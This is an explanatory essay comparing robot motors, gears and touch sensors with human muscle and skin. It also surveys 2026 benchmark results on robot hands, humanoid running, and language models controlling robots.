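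## Robot motors and touch sensors compared with muscle and skin

When a remotely controlled robot fails at a job, its parts may be worse than a person's, or its builders may have combined good parts badly. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) compared the parts of running robots with those of running animals, and *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* (Riener, Rabezzana and Zimmermann, 2023) compared the parts of 27 legged robots with those of people. Both reviews found that most robot parts equal or beat their biological counterparts, but that the complete robots did much worse.

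The torque and power ranges in the table come from *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024). The lifetime of muscle comes from *HASEL Artificial Muscles for a New Generation of Lifelike Robots*, a review of soft, fluid-filled actuators. Torque is turning force, measured in newton-meters (Nm). A 100-gram weight at the end of a one-meter lever exerts roughly 1 Nm.

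| Property | Muscle, nerve or skin | Robot part | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak torque per kilogram | 6–133 Nm (100–133 in human elbows and ankles) | 48–164 Nm for a motor with its transmission | About equal |
| Power per kilogram | 50–350 W (117 in the human knee) | 94–426 W for a motor with its transmission | Robot, slightly |
| Efficiency | 30–40% | Over 90% for the motor alone | Robot |
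| Signal delay along a limb | 10–500 milliseconds | About a thousand times shorter | Robot |
| Torque per kilogram when every dimension halves | Unchanged | Falls by about 30% (an estimate, explained below) | Muscle |
| Self-repair | Regenerates, and lasts about a billion movements | None | Muscle |
| Touch sensors in one hand | About 17,000 | 17 and 94 in two recent hands | Skin |
| Finest detail at the fingertip | 1.8 mm | 0.1 mm | Robot |

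### Torque and power

Whether muscle or electric motors deliver more power per kilogram depends on which published figures are used. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025) gives about 500 watts per kilogram for muscle, five times its figure of 100 for ordinary electric motors. Riener and colleagues give 312 for motors, about six times their figure of 50 for a human biceps working continuously. Most of the difference comes from what each figure includes. The same biceps can reach 100–400 watts per kilogram in a short burst, and motors differ widely in design.

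The comparison also depends on whether the power-to-weight figure covers the whole actuator. Burden's supplement lists bare motors at 1,000 to 10,000 watts per kilogram, but most of the motor's advantage over muscle disappears once engineers add the gearbox and spring needed for a usable joint. *Compliant actuators that mimic biological muscle performance* (2023) reports 112 watts per kilogram for its own compact unit and at most about 36 for three others. Riener and colleagues acknowledge that their motor figures leave out gears, cooling, cables and batteries, and that including these would probably put muscle ahead.

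Even a fair figure for one part is a poor guide to what a robot can do with it. *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026) describes an actuator with 68% more sustained torque per kilogram than a commercial one already used in robot arms and legs. In a simulated jump, the new actuator raised the robot by 1.008 meters instead of 0.930, a gain of 8%. In *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids*, Sunbeam (2025) similarly objects to claims of "human-level" motors, because a joint may match a person's peak torque when stationary and peak speed when unloaded, yet be unable to deliver both together at the angle the task requires for more than a few seconds.

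### Why motors need gears

Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque for their weight. One motor in Burden's supplement peaks at 14 Nm per kilogram without gears, about a tenth of what the muscles that bend a human elbow produce. *AthenaZero* (2026) describes a two-armed robot for fast movements whose designers wanted about 90 Nm at the shoulder. Without gears, each of the three shoulder joints would need more than 6 kilograms of such motors. A gearbox that slows a motor by a factor of $N$ multiplies its torque by $N$, minus friction losses.

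The cost is inertia, the resistance of a body to changes in its motion. When the joint turns at speed $\omega$, the motor inside it turns at $N\omega$. If the spinning part of the motor has inertia $J$, its energy of motion is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}J(N\omega)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(N^2J)\,\omega^2$$

The motor therefore resists a push on the joint as if its inertia were $N^2J$. One factor of $N$ comes from the motor having to accelerate $N$ times as much as the joint, and the other from the gears multiplying the motor's resistance by $N$.

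Without gears, however, the motor overheats. Its torque is proportional to the current $I$, and its wires turn electricity into heat at a rate of $I^2R$, where $R$ is their resistance. Engineers combine these facts in the motor constant $K_M$, the torque a motor produces per square root of a watt of heat. For a torque $\tau$ at the joint, the heat is

$$P = I^2R = \left(\frac{\tau}{N K_M}\right)^2$$

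Doubling the force quadruples the heat, while doubling the gear ratio $N$ cuts the heat to a quarter but quadruples the apparent inertia. The product of heat and apparent inertia is $\tau^2 J/K_M^2$, which doesn't depend on $N$, so no choice of gears can reduce both. An engineer needs a better motor to do that, which is why *Alternative Metrics to Select Motors for Quasi-Direct Drive Actuators* (2022) recommends choosing motors by measures that don't depend on the gear ratio.

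A finger shows how tight this trade is. *PACT* (2026), on the design of a tendon-driven hand, models a finger that weighs 80 grams and is 90 mm long. The smaller of its two types of motor can sustain 0.14 Nm through a 5:1 gearbox. Tendons change the leverage again in the real design, but if the gearbox turned the knuckle directly, the tip of the straight finger could press with $0.14/0.09 = 1.6$ newtons, enough to hold up about 160 grams. Holding up a kilogram would take about 0.9 Nm at the knuckle, 6.4 times as much.

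There are two ways to get it:

- **More current.** The heat rises by a factor of $6.4^2$, or 41. The motor can't do this even briefly, since its peak of 0.40 Nm gives only 4.4 newtons at the fingertip and already produces eight times the sustainable heat.
- **More gearing.** A ratio of 32:1 gives the torque without extra heat. The motor's apparent inertia rises from $1.7\times10^{-5}$ to $7.0\times10^{-4}$ kg·m². The finger's own inertia, if its mass is evenly spread, is about $2.2\times10^{-4}$.

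The motor adds 8% to the finger's inertia with the original gears, but with the new ones the finger hits objects as if it had more than four times its actual inertia. Speed is less of a problem, since the motor could still bend the finger 90 degrees in about 0.2 seconds.

High gearing also makes a joint less sensitive. An outside force must overcome apparent inertia and gear friction before it affects the motor, so the motor current becomes a poor measure of what the finger is touching. *Tello Leg* (2022), on the design of a humanoid's leg, concludes that designers can't keep raising the gear ratio because the joint's resistance to outside forces grows faster than its strength.

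Two exoskeletons for children's knees show the trade-off in a larger joint. *Design and Actuator Optimization of Lightweight and Compliant Knee Exoskeleton* (2021) reports an apparent inertia of 128 kg·cm² for its own device, which has 36:1 gears, and 780 kg·cm² for an earlier one with 153:1 gears. The earlier device's inertia is about six times as high. With identical motors it would have been about 18 times as high, so the earlier device probably had a motor with a lighter rotor.

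Designers of robot hands often limit heat by running the motors below their full strength. Two recent hands use the same 23-gram motor, which draws 0.8 amperes at maximum torque. One of them, described in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2025), limits the motor to 0.3 amperes in normal use and cools it with a fan. The lower current reduces torque by more than 60% and heat by about 86%.

### Motors the size of a finger

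Unlike muscles, motors produce less torque per kilogram as they get smaller. If every dimension of a muscle is halved, its cross-section, and so its force, falls to a quarter. The lever it pulls on is also half as long, so its torque falls to an eighth. Its mass falls to an eighth too, so its torque per kilogram stays the same.

The force in a motor depends on the current and on the length of wire in the magnetic field. If every dimension is halved and each square millimeter of wire carries as much current as before, the total current falls to a quarter and the length to half. The force then falls to an eighth and the torque to a sixteenth. Mass falls to an eighth, so torque per kilogram is halved. But a small motor has more surface for its volume and sheds heat better, which allows about 1.4 times as much current per square millimeter and reduces the loss in torque per kilogram to about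 30%.

A gearbox can restore the torque, but the half-size motor needs about eleven times the gearing to match the original. Its rotor has 1/32 of the inertia, and the gears multiply that by 128, so the joint has four times the apparent inertia. This calculation assumes that both motors have the same shape and cooling, but it at least explains why a design that works well in a hip is hard to shrink into a knuckle.

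*Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020) reports that the actuators of miniature robots reached, on average, 340% higher peak power per kilogram than biological muscle. They could do so only briefly before overheating, and the figure excludes the weight of the transmission. A small motor suits a flapping wing, which needs speed. A finger often needs to squeeze an object and hold it still, and while holding still, even an efficient motor turns all its electricity into heat.

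Hand designers also have to fit the motors and gears into a small space. *MCR-Bionic Hand* (2026) sets out the options. Motors in the joints respond quickly but take up space. Motors in the forearm, pulling on tendons, keep the fingers light but add friction, slack and interference at the wrist. A hand can use fewer motors if each one drives several joints, but those joints then can't move independently. *Doing More with Less* (2026) describes how gears alone can make a finger too thick, because the torque needed grows towards the knuckle. Its design splits the gear train into two stages to avoid one oversized gear.

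The muscles that drive strong finger movements are mostly in the forearm, where they fit well because muscle can take almost any shape and wrap around its neighbors. Artificial muscles might eventually do the same, but those small enough to fit in a forearm are still weak. The hand in *A Sensorless, Inherently Compliant Anthropomorphic Musculoskeletal Hand Driven by Electrohydraulic Actuators* (2026) has such muscles in a human-sized forearm, and its index finger and thumb press with only 0.53 and 0.26 newtons. Its designers suspect that friction between the tightly packed muscles partly explains the fingers' limited range of motion.

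Artificial muscles also wear out much sooner than natural muscle, lasting about a million movements against a billion, according to the HASEL review. At one movement a second, that is 12 days compared with 32 years. Conventional motors last far longer than 12 days, but they don't heal either. Whether that matters for a business depends on what a replacement costs and how long the robot stands idle.

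### Strength and degrees of freedom

An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, according to the Construction Physics newsletter, quoted in Inference Magazine. Among older robot hands, NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow Dexterous Hand 4 kilograms. *DexLink Hand* (2026) describes a hand from June 2026 that is about the size of an adult's, weighs 320 grams and holds a load of more than 100 newtons, or about 10 kilograms. Each finger presses with more than 6 newtons and withstands a pull of more than 60 newtons.

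This hand can carry only slightly more than Robonaut 2 and about half as much as an average man. Squeezing is a harder test than carrying, since a locked finger can hold a bag with little work from its motor. Riener and colleagues put the fist force of a fairly strong man at 484 newtons, but the DexLink figures don't include an equivalent. Fingers can be stronger if the motors don't have to fit inside the hand. *Antagonistic Bowden-Cable Actuation of a Lightweight Robotic Hand* (2025) reports 18 newtons at each fingertip and 22 at the thumb, with cables running to motors elsewhere on the robot.

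Robot hands have largely caught up with human hands in degrees of freedom. Riener and colleagues count about 27 in the human hand and 20 in the Shadow hand, and the most flexible robot hands that Newman found in 2026 also have 27. Other counts for the human hand are a little lower because anatomists and engineers don't always include the same small movements. DexLink has 20 joints but only 16 motors, so some joints can't move independently.

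The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA analyzed the parts and costs of humanoid robots and calls flexible hands the biggest hardware bottleneck. It also finds that motors, gears, batteries and sensors only partly meet industry's needs for robustness, lifetime and price.

### What skin can feel

Brooks takes the figure of 17,000 receptors from research on the hairless skin of the hand. About 1,000 of them are at the tip of each finger, and the rest are spread much more thinly. There are several kinds of receptor. Merkel cells respond to gentle pressure and help people recognize shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles detect the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. Pacinian corpuscles, deeper in the skin, detect other vibrations, and Ruffini endings respond when the skin stretches. Other nerve endings sense temperature and pain, and sensors in the muscles and tendons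 measure stretch and tension.

Most robots have far fewer sensors than a person. A typical running robot has fewer than 100 mechanical sensors, usually one angle sensor per joint, according to the supplement to Burden and colleagues' paper. The paper itself puts the human totals at roughly 200,000 touch receptors and 50,000 stretch receptors. (The figures in the supplement are a tenth of these, but 20,000 touch receptors is too few for a whole body if each hand has about 17,000.) Inference Magazine mentions two robot hands, and the better equipped one, made by Unitree, has 94 touch sensors, about one for every 180 touch receptors in a human hand.

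Individual robot sensors are better than individual biological receptors. Riener and colleagues report that pressure sensors can locate a touch to within 0.1 mm, while a human fingertip distinguishes points about 1.8 mm apart. The best artificial strain sensors detect changes at least a thousand times smaller than animal receptors can. A robot can also measure force at its wrist to within 1% of the sensor's range, which people can't do.

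Touch is still a weakness because a robot needs thousands of sensors over a curved, soft surface, wires that survive constant bending, and a covering that can withstand rubbing against metal and cardboard all day. The sensors also have to distinguish pressing from sliding and stretching. A fingertip with thousands of pressure sensors may still have no direct measure of sideways pull. Worn sensors also need a technician, because they can't renew themselves the way the surface of skin does.

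Inference Magazine describes three projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency, that try to close the gap between artificial and human skin. One combines force, directional strain and temperature sensors in a single artificial skin. Another locates a force using voltage changes in a continuously conducting material, and the third uses changes in magnetic fields. The magazine argues that AI could help choose materials and sensor layouts, but that simulation can't fully replace testing how a skin holds up after a month of intense use. That seems right, and the need for physical testing limits how far better software could speed up the development of artificial skin.

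### Nerves and wires

Riener and colleagues report that nerve signals travel at 2 to 100 meters a second. A signal therefore takes 10 to 500 milliseconds to travel along a one-meter nerve, not counting the time the brain needs to process it. Burden and colleagues calculate that an Ethernet cable is at least a thousand times faster than a nerve, and they don't think biology could practically match that speed. Most motors also respond faster than muscle, which depends on fairly slow chemical processes. AthenaZero's computer sends every motor a new command 1,000 times a second.

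Robots with learned software lose much of this lead. With the π0.7 model of Ai and colleagues, a robot typically acts for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds before it switches to commands based on newer images, a delay about as long as that of the slowest nerves. Each motor's controller reacts much sooner if a joint is out of position, but it cannot detect that a cup is slipping.

People manage with slow nerves, so faster wiring can't be what today's robots lack. Burden and colleagues suggest that people manage partly because the nervous system predicts what is about to happen instead of waiting for the signal.

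### Numb fingers, hooks and gloves

If skilled work needed human-like hands, people who lost fingers or part of their sense of touch would be unable to do it. The match experiment from Johansson's laboratory tests this for loss of touch. With numb fingertips, the woman mainly had trouble picking up a match and turning it the right way round, when her fingers partly hid it.

She had lost less feeling than it may seem, because numbing all five fingertips would silence only about 5,000 of the hand's 17,000 receptors. The remaining 12,000 or so are more than a hundred times as many as Unitree's hand has. But she had no time to get used to the numbness, and with a month's practice she might have become much faster. One woman's performance with a matchbox is weak evidence for any precise claim about how much touch matters.

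The farmers with split-hook prostheses whom Binder mentions are better evidence about long practice. A split hook has two metal fingers that open and close. It has no sensors and only one degree of freedom, compared with about 27 in a hand. If people can run a farm with it, much useful work doesn't depend on the shape of the hand. But the wearer opens a traditional hook by pulling a cable with the shoulder, and so feels some of the force through the harness. Many wearers also have a second, intact hand for delicate tasks. The example also doesn't include how long each chore takes, which would matter to an employer.

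The timings with hand-held grippers fill part of that gap, since people took only 1.5 to 2.1 times as long with them as with bare hands. Thick gloves are a milder handicap of the same kind. Welders and firefighters do skilled work in them, but small objects such as coins are hard to pick up.

Surgical robots take away even more of the surgeon's sense of touch. Surgeons have traditionally operated the da Vinci robot by sight, using slim instruments with tiny jaws. Riener and colleagues put its accuracy at about 1 mm, comparable to a surgeon's own, but that accuracy requires a stationary machine weighing 545 kilograms.

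Together these cases suggest that sight can replace touch when the point of contact is visible to the camera and the object tolerates a fairly wide range of forces. Holson, whose list of chores Physical Intelligence took up, uses these conditions to explain why robots learned to fold laundry early. Towels and T-shirts don't require much force at the wrist. A hand that only opens and closes can pinch and lift them, the camera shows whether the grasp is good, and an error of 1 to 3 cm doesn't matter. Neither condition holds for a match in a box, a marble rolling between the fingers, or a key at the bottom of a bag.

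Copying the human hand more closely doesn't always make a robot hand better. In the hand from *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, the ring and little fingers spread together instead of separately. This saves a degree of freedom, and the designers report that it improves grasping. A robot maker has good reason to leave out human features that require a motor and contribute little. Touch is harder to leave out, and it matters most in jobs where nobody can rearrange the objects for the camera, such as repairing an engine or helping someone get dressed.

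### Legs and hands

On August 25, 2026, a humanoid robot ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58 seconds. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that the previous robot record, 9.39 seconds, had been set three days earlier. The fastest robot at the 2025 games took more than 20 seconds. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) adds that in April another humanoid, made by the phone maker Honor, won a half-marathon while navigating on its own. Its time of 50 minutes and 26 seconds was also faster than any person's.

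In 2023 Riener and colleagues gave the top running speed of Atlas, then one of the best humanoids, as 2.5 meters a second. The humanoid record is now an average of 11.3 meters a second. Motors didn't become four times better in three years, so most of the gain must have come from using them better. This fits what Burden and colleagues concluded in 2024, that robots lost to animals mainly because engineers didn't know how to combine good parts.

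Hardware and software have both contributed to faster robot running. Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, notes that Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 cm before the games. However, *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) finds that quadrupedal robots are still much slower than mammals, even though their actuators already surpass muscle in power per kilogram and peak torque.

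A sprint suits a robot's strengths. Legs have room for large motors, which give more torque per kilogram and need less gearing. The robot touches only the track, which is flat and predictable, and it can sense most of what it needs through its joints and a balance sensor. Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that "the floor doesn't do anything." A hand, by contrast, needs many small motors in a small space, and the objects it handles may bend, slip, roll or break.

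The record-breaking robot ran into a padded barrier at the finish and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the run a significant milestone, but said the fall raised harder questions about whether robots can stop safely, notice obstacles, recover from mistakes and keep working.

Robot hands have had no comparable breakthrough. In January 2026 Holson published a second, harder list of tasks, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, a week after the sprint, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of them. Catching the egg requires quick fingers with little inertia, which small, highly geared motors don't provide. The robot must also react within a fraction of a second, which it can't do if its model waits 0.3 seconds for new images.

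## How far autonomous control falls short

The best way to measure how much poor software limits a robot is to have a person and a trained model control the same robot. When Ai and colleagues tried this with shirts, the person and the model did equally well, at about 80%. A rougher comparison is possible for any robot that learned from teleoperation. Each successful demonstration shows that a person could do the task with that hardware, so the hardware can't be the only reason the trained robot fails. It can still contribute, since the operator may have failed several times before recording a success.

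### The Humanoid Olympics

The fifteen chores Benjie Holson proposed for robots in September 2025 are a good test because the company that attempted them didn't choose them. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson warned that although robots could already fold laundry, the same methods might not work for every task. He divided the chores into five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task, and demonstrated them himself. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he thought home robots were 15 years away.

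For *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (December 2025), Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, using less than nine hours of new data for most tasks.

| Event | Gold task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Done |
| Laundry | Turn a dress shirt right side out and hang it up | Gripper too wide for the sleeve; robot turned a sock inside out instead (silver) |
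| Basic tools | Unlock something with a key | Done |
| Fingertips | Peel an orange | Impossible with the gripper alone; robot used a metal tool, which broke the rules |
| Wet hands | Wash a greasy pan | Done |

Software probably caused most of the robot's failures, because they happened on tasks that its body could do. On average, the robot succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. If a success counts as full progress, the failed attempts got about 42% of the way, since $0.52 + 0.48 \times 0.42 \approx 0.72$. Hardware looks like the main limit in the table because the robot did every gold task that its gripper allowed, but a task counts as done in the table if the robot managed it even once.

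The company says it could have done more to raise the success rate. It mentions the practice method of Amin and colleagues, which roughly halved failures on some hard tasks. Halving failures here would raise success from 52% to 76%.

Success with one lock doesn't show that a robot can open others. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that the robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. They estimate that it took about five times as long as a person with the key, and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt, which is well outside the usual range of four to ten times.

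In his second list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson asks for longer jobs that use the whole body. In one, the robot helps a person carry a coffee table through a door, which it has to open while holding the table. In another, it pulls a bag out of a trashcan, takes it down two or three steps and through a gate, puts it into a larger bin and drags the bin to the curb. The gold task in the same group is to get into a car and buckle up. Entrants must send an uncut video. Fixed arms on a table can't attempt these three tasks, and few laboratories have a suitable robot, which may partly explain why no one had announced a solution by early September 2026.

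### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated robots on 14 tasks, judging each task by the best robot of any shape they could find. They used a five-level scale based on reliability, speed, cost and transfer.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research (only fragments shown) | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
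| Validated in the lab (most abilities shown in controlled conditions) | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking items of varied weight and fragility; navigating underwater |

Companies already use robots for all three navigation tasks, but for only one of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation requires less precision. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

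The survey calls transfer the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations show a robot that engineers fine-tuned for one task in one place, and the survey advises readers not to assume transfer unless someone has shown it. The main exceptions are folding laundry and tidying bedrooms. One Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and another, trained on data from around 104 homes, tidied bedrooms it had never seen. But a new home may be an easier change than a nearly full dishwasher or plates with dried food on them, and nobody had tested those variations. The newer π0.7 model still loses 10 to 30 percentage points or more on unfamiliar tasks.

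Having to retrain a robot when its surroundings change is a bigger problem for a family, which may buy new pans, than for a warehouse, which can arrange its shelves around the robot and keep them that way.

The survey treats speed as a smaller problem. Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day, and a household robot can work while everyone is out. The argument about homes is convincing, but the one about long hours is weaker, because a robot working 20 hours matches a person's eight-hour shift only if it takes at most 2.5 times as long. Figure's package-sorting humanoid, at roughly a quarter of a worker's speed, would do five hours of human work in a 20-hour day. At $30 an hour, that work is worth $150 a day, which would cover the price of a $30,000 robot in 200 days and a $300,000 robot in five and a half years. Slowness is therefore a serious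 problem mainly for expensive robots.

### Errors in long jobs

Several of the tasks at the bottom of Epoch AI's scale have many steps. Without recovery, a success rate of $p$ per step gives a job of $n$ steps a success rate of

$$S = p^n$$

| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A robot that completes each step correctly 95% of the time looks competent in a short video but almost never finishes a 100-step job. To finish nine out of ten such jobs, it can average only about one error per 950 steps.

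The same arithmetic applies to longer stages with lower success rates. A robot that completes each of five stages 70% of the time, the middle of π0.7's range for unfamiliar tasks, would complete all five about 17% of the time. Huxiu's *世界模型爆火，GPT-6把手伸向机器人* (2026) reports that the best of 12 open robot models tested by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reached 16.7% on combinations of complex tasks. The match between the two figures is a coincidence, but fairly good skills can still produce a poor result when a task combines several of them.

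Retrying each failed stage once, with the same 70% chance of success, would raise the five-stage job's success rate from 17% to 62%. But the second attempt has to differ from the first. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes simulations in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier moves, but in only two without the record. In the other two, it picked up the block and then repeated the same failed placement.

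Some errors also do no lasting harm. A Dyna Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. About five napkins came out badly, and each time the robot went on to the next one. If one bad fold had ended the run, the chance of reaching 850 napkins would have been 0.6%. Errors matter much more in cooking, where a robot that is late at the stove can't undo the mistake. A day of short, separate tasks is therefore much easier to automate than a job of the same length in which each step depends on the last.

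Jonathan Hurst told OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) that true progress would mean humanoids working on their own for hours in warehouses and factories and producing real economic value. Dyna's robots, which are not humanoids, come close to that standard. According to Rivière and Denain, they folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the work was acceptable. But towels and napkins are uniform, and no company had yet deployed a robot to fold the full range of ordinary clothes.

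### Language models at the controls

The robots in Epoch AI's survey mostly use models that companies trained on robot data. In 2026, researchers began using general language models to control robots, which few people had expected to work well so soon.

In July, models were still poor at controlling robots directly. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), several models steered a simulated arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received new images and readings from force sensors in the gripper. The simulation stopped while the model was thinking, so slowness did not count against it, but the models still succeeded between 0 and 5.5% of the time. They did far better when they could supervise a vision-language-action model that proposed the movements. The models were 200 to 400 times too slow to control legs directly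 in real time, because balancing needs about 83 commands a second and they produced 0.2 to 0.4.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that the model put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Wenli Xiao of Carnegie Mellon University recorded a person doing a new task and gave Astra the video, and it repeated the task with a robot arm on the first try. Physical Intelligence's robot had needed about eight hours of data to learn the sock task. One video on social media is weak evidence of reliability, but learning from a single example is the kind of transfer that Rivière and Denain found missing.

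Average scores for these models depend heavily on the test. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) gives Astra a success rate of 76% on one set of tasks, RoboTwin 2.0, and 27% on another, RoboDojo.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) has one of the clearest designs. A language model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. It practices each of ten tasks five times and keeps only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. This tests transfer directly, but only between versions of the same task.

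GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Like every other model, it also always walked to its goal without moving a package. If all the walking episodes count as successes, these four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61, and the other 21 came from 50 episodes of chess, watering plants, pouring coffee water, shelving a box and loading a dishwasher. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. They did little better with the dishwasher, racking only five dishes in 90 episodes.

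Robots in general can load a dishwasher. Figure's humanoid has done it with real glasses, bowls and plates, only about 40% slower than a person. But Figure's robot has different hands, so the G1's hands may be part of the problem. To find out, a human operator would have to try the task with the same simulated robot.

Tests on real arms give better evidence about hardware. The robotics company XDOF has a set of 16 tasks for two-armed robots, such as grasping objects, using tools and handling cloth, and makes 30 attempts at each. iFeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and that GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, succeeded 41.2% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra also managed to spread out a T-shirt, a task at which all 143 valid attempts XDOF had previously recorded, by various models, had failed. The grippers therefore did not cause those failures,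 though an engineer who had seen only the failures could reasonably have thought so.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on robot control in Robots' Last Exam, a new test based on real work such as making milk tea and coffee, according to Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

Cost is a problem too. In one real-robot test, the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, which ranks robot models. Those figures evidently include the failures, so a single attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $11.50. If the pace since September lasts another year, Playground expects the top system to finish nine in ten at about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish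 about a quarter. Even $12 is a lot for a task that might take a person a minute, which costs 50 cents at $30 an hour. Playground's projection assumes only that the models fail less, so the price of computing would also have to fall to bring the cost near that of a person.

### General intelligence or robot data

Whether better general AI will close the rest of the gap depends on what the robots still lack, which Physical Intelligence argues is experience. People don't write down how to move an arm to scrub a pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words, so a model can't learn it from text. The company fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model on the same Olympic tasks without first training it on other robot data. That model never succeeded and got 9% of the way on average.

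Nine months later, Astra controlled robot arms directly, without a specialized robot model, and was briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, ahead of Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, found roboticists divided over what this means. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually handle both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over everything, because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Astra is also far too large to run on a robot, which would need a smaller model of its own in case the connection failed.

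Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, has moved closer to Zhang's view. In Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), he says that his biggest mistake was not believing in AI enough, and that robots may tidy rooms on command by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Unitree is known for its robot bodies, so he would benefit if another company supplied the intelligence.

In January 2026, eight months before Astra, Yann LeCun said that no humanoid company knew how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. The largest advance since then came from outside the humanoid companies, which fits his remark, but it came from the kind of model he has long criticized.

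It's less clear that the jump came from *general* progress. Playground compared 21 language models and found that those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81, which supports Zhang. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher on Playground's robot index than its coding scores predict, so its odds of outscoring a rival are about nine times what those scores imply. Playground argues that the laboratories are now training their models specifically for robots, though it notes that public results can't identify the cause. If Playground is right, robot data (or at least robot practice in simulation) still matters, and the general-purpose companies have started to use it.

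The remaining failures also suggest that robot-specific training is still useful. In the RoboColiseum simulations, four leading language models beat specialized models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialized model called Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, the language models recognized a pot they had to lift with two arms but grasped it awkwardly. The problem was a lack of knowledge rather than movement skill, and a hint to hold the pot by its handles fixed it without any robot data. A hint probably wouldn't fix a failure to fit a puzzle piece.

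For now, combinations often do better than either kind of model alone. Huxiu reports that letting Astra approve or reject the movements proposed by a vision-language-action model raised the success rate from 5.83% to 25.83%, with no new data or retraining. Berman and colleagues found that supervision usually reduced performance somewhat, but that the strongest models helped on tasks the robot-trained model could not do alone. These findings would be consistent if supervision helps most where the other model is weak. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) also reports higher overall performance from combined systems in several manipulation studies. In some successful cases, Astra only set up the situation so that a learned model could carry out the next movement.

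General models now show the transfer that Epoch AI found missing in February, but robot-trained models are still faster and better at handling contact. Williams expects general models to help with speed and contact too, by building simulations and producing training data for the smaller models. If so, both sides of the dispute would be partly right, and improvements in general AI would ease the shortage of robot data.

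### How much of the slowness comes from the body

The timings with hand-held grippers, which made people 1.5 to 2.1 times slower, give a rough answer. Suppose a perfectly controlled robot would take $g$ times as long as a person and the real one takes $k$ times as long. The body's share of the extra time is then

$$\frac{g-1}{k-1}$$

With $g = 2$, the body accounts for a third of the delay in a robot four times slower than a person, and a ninth in one ten times slower. With $g = 1.5$, the shares are a sixth and an eighteenth. Most of the rest should be software, including slow habits the robot learned from its operators.

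This probably understates the body's share for delicate work, because a robot without touch may have to move slowly around a keyhole however good its controller is. Physical Intelligence's robot took five times as long as a person on the key task. If missing touch slowed it fourfold, as numb fingertips did in the match experiment, the lack of touch would account for three-quarters of the extra time.

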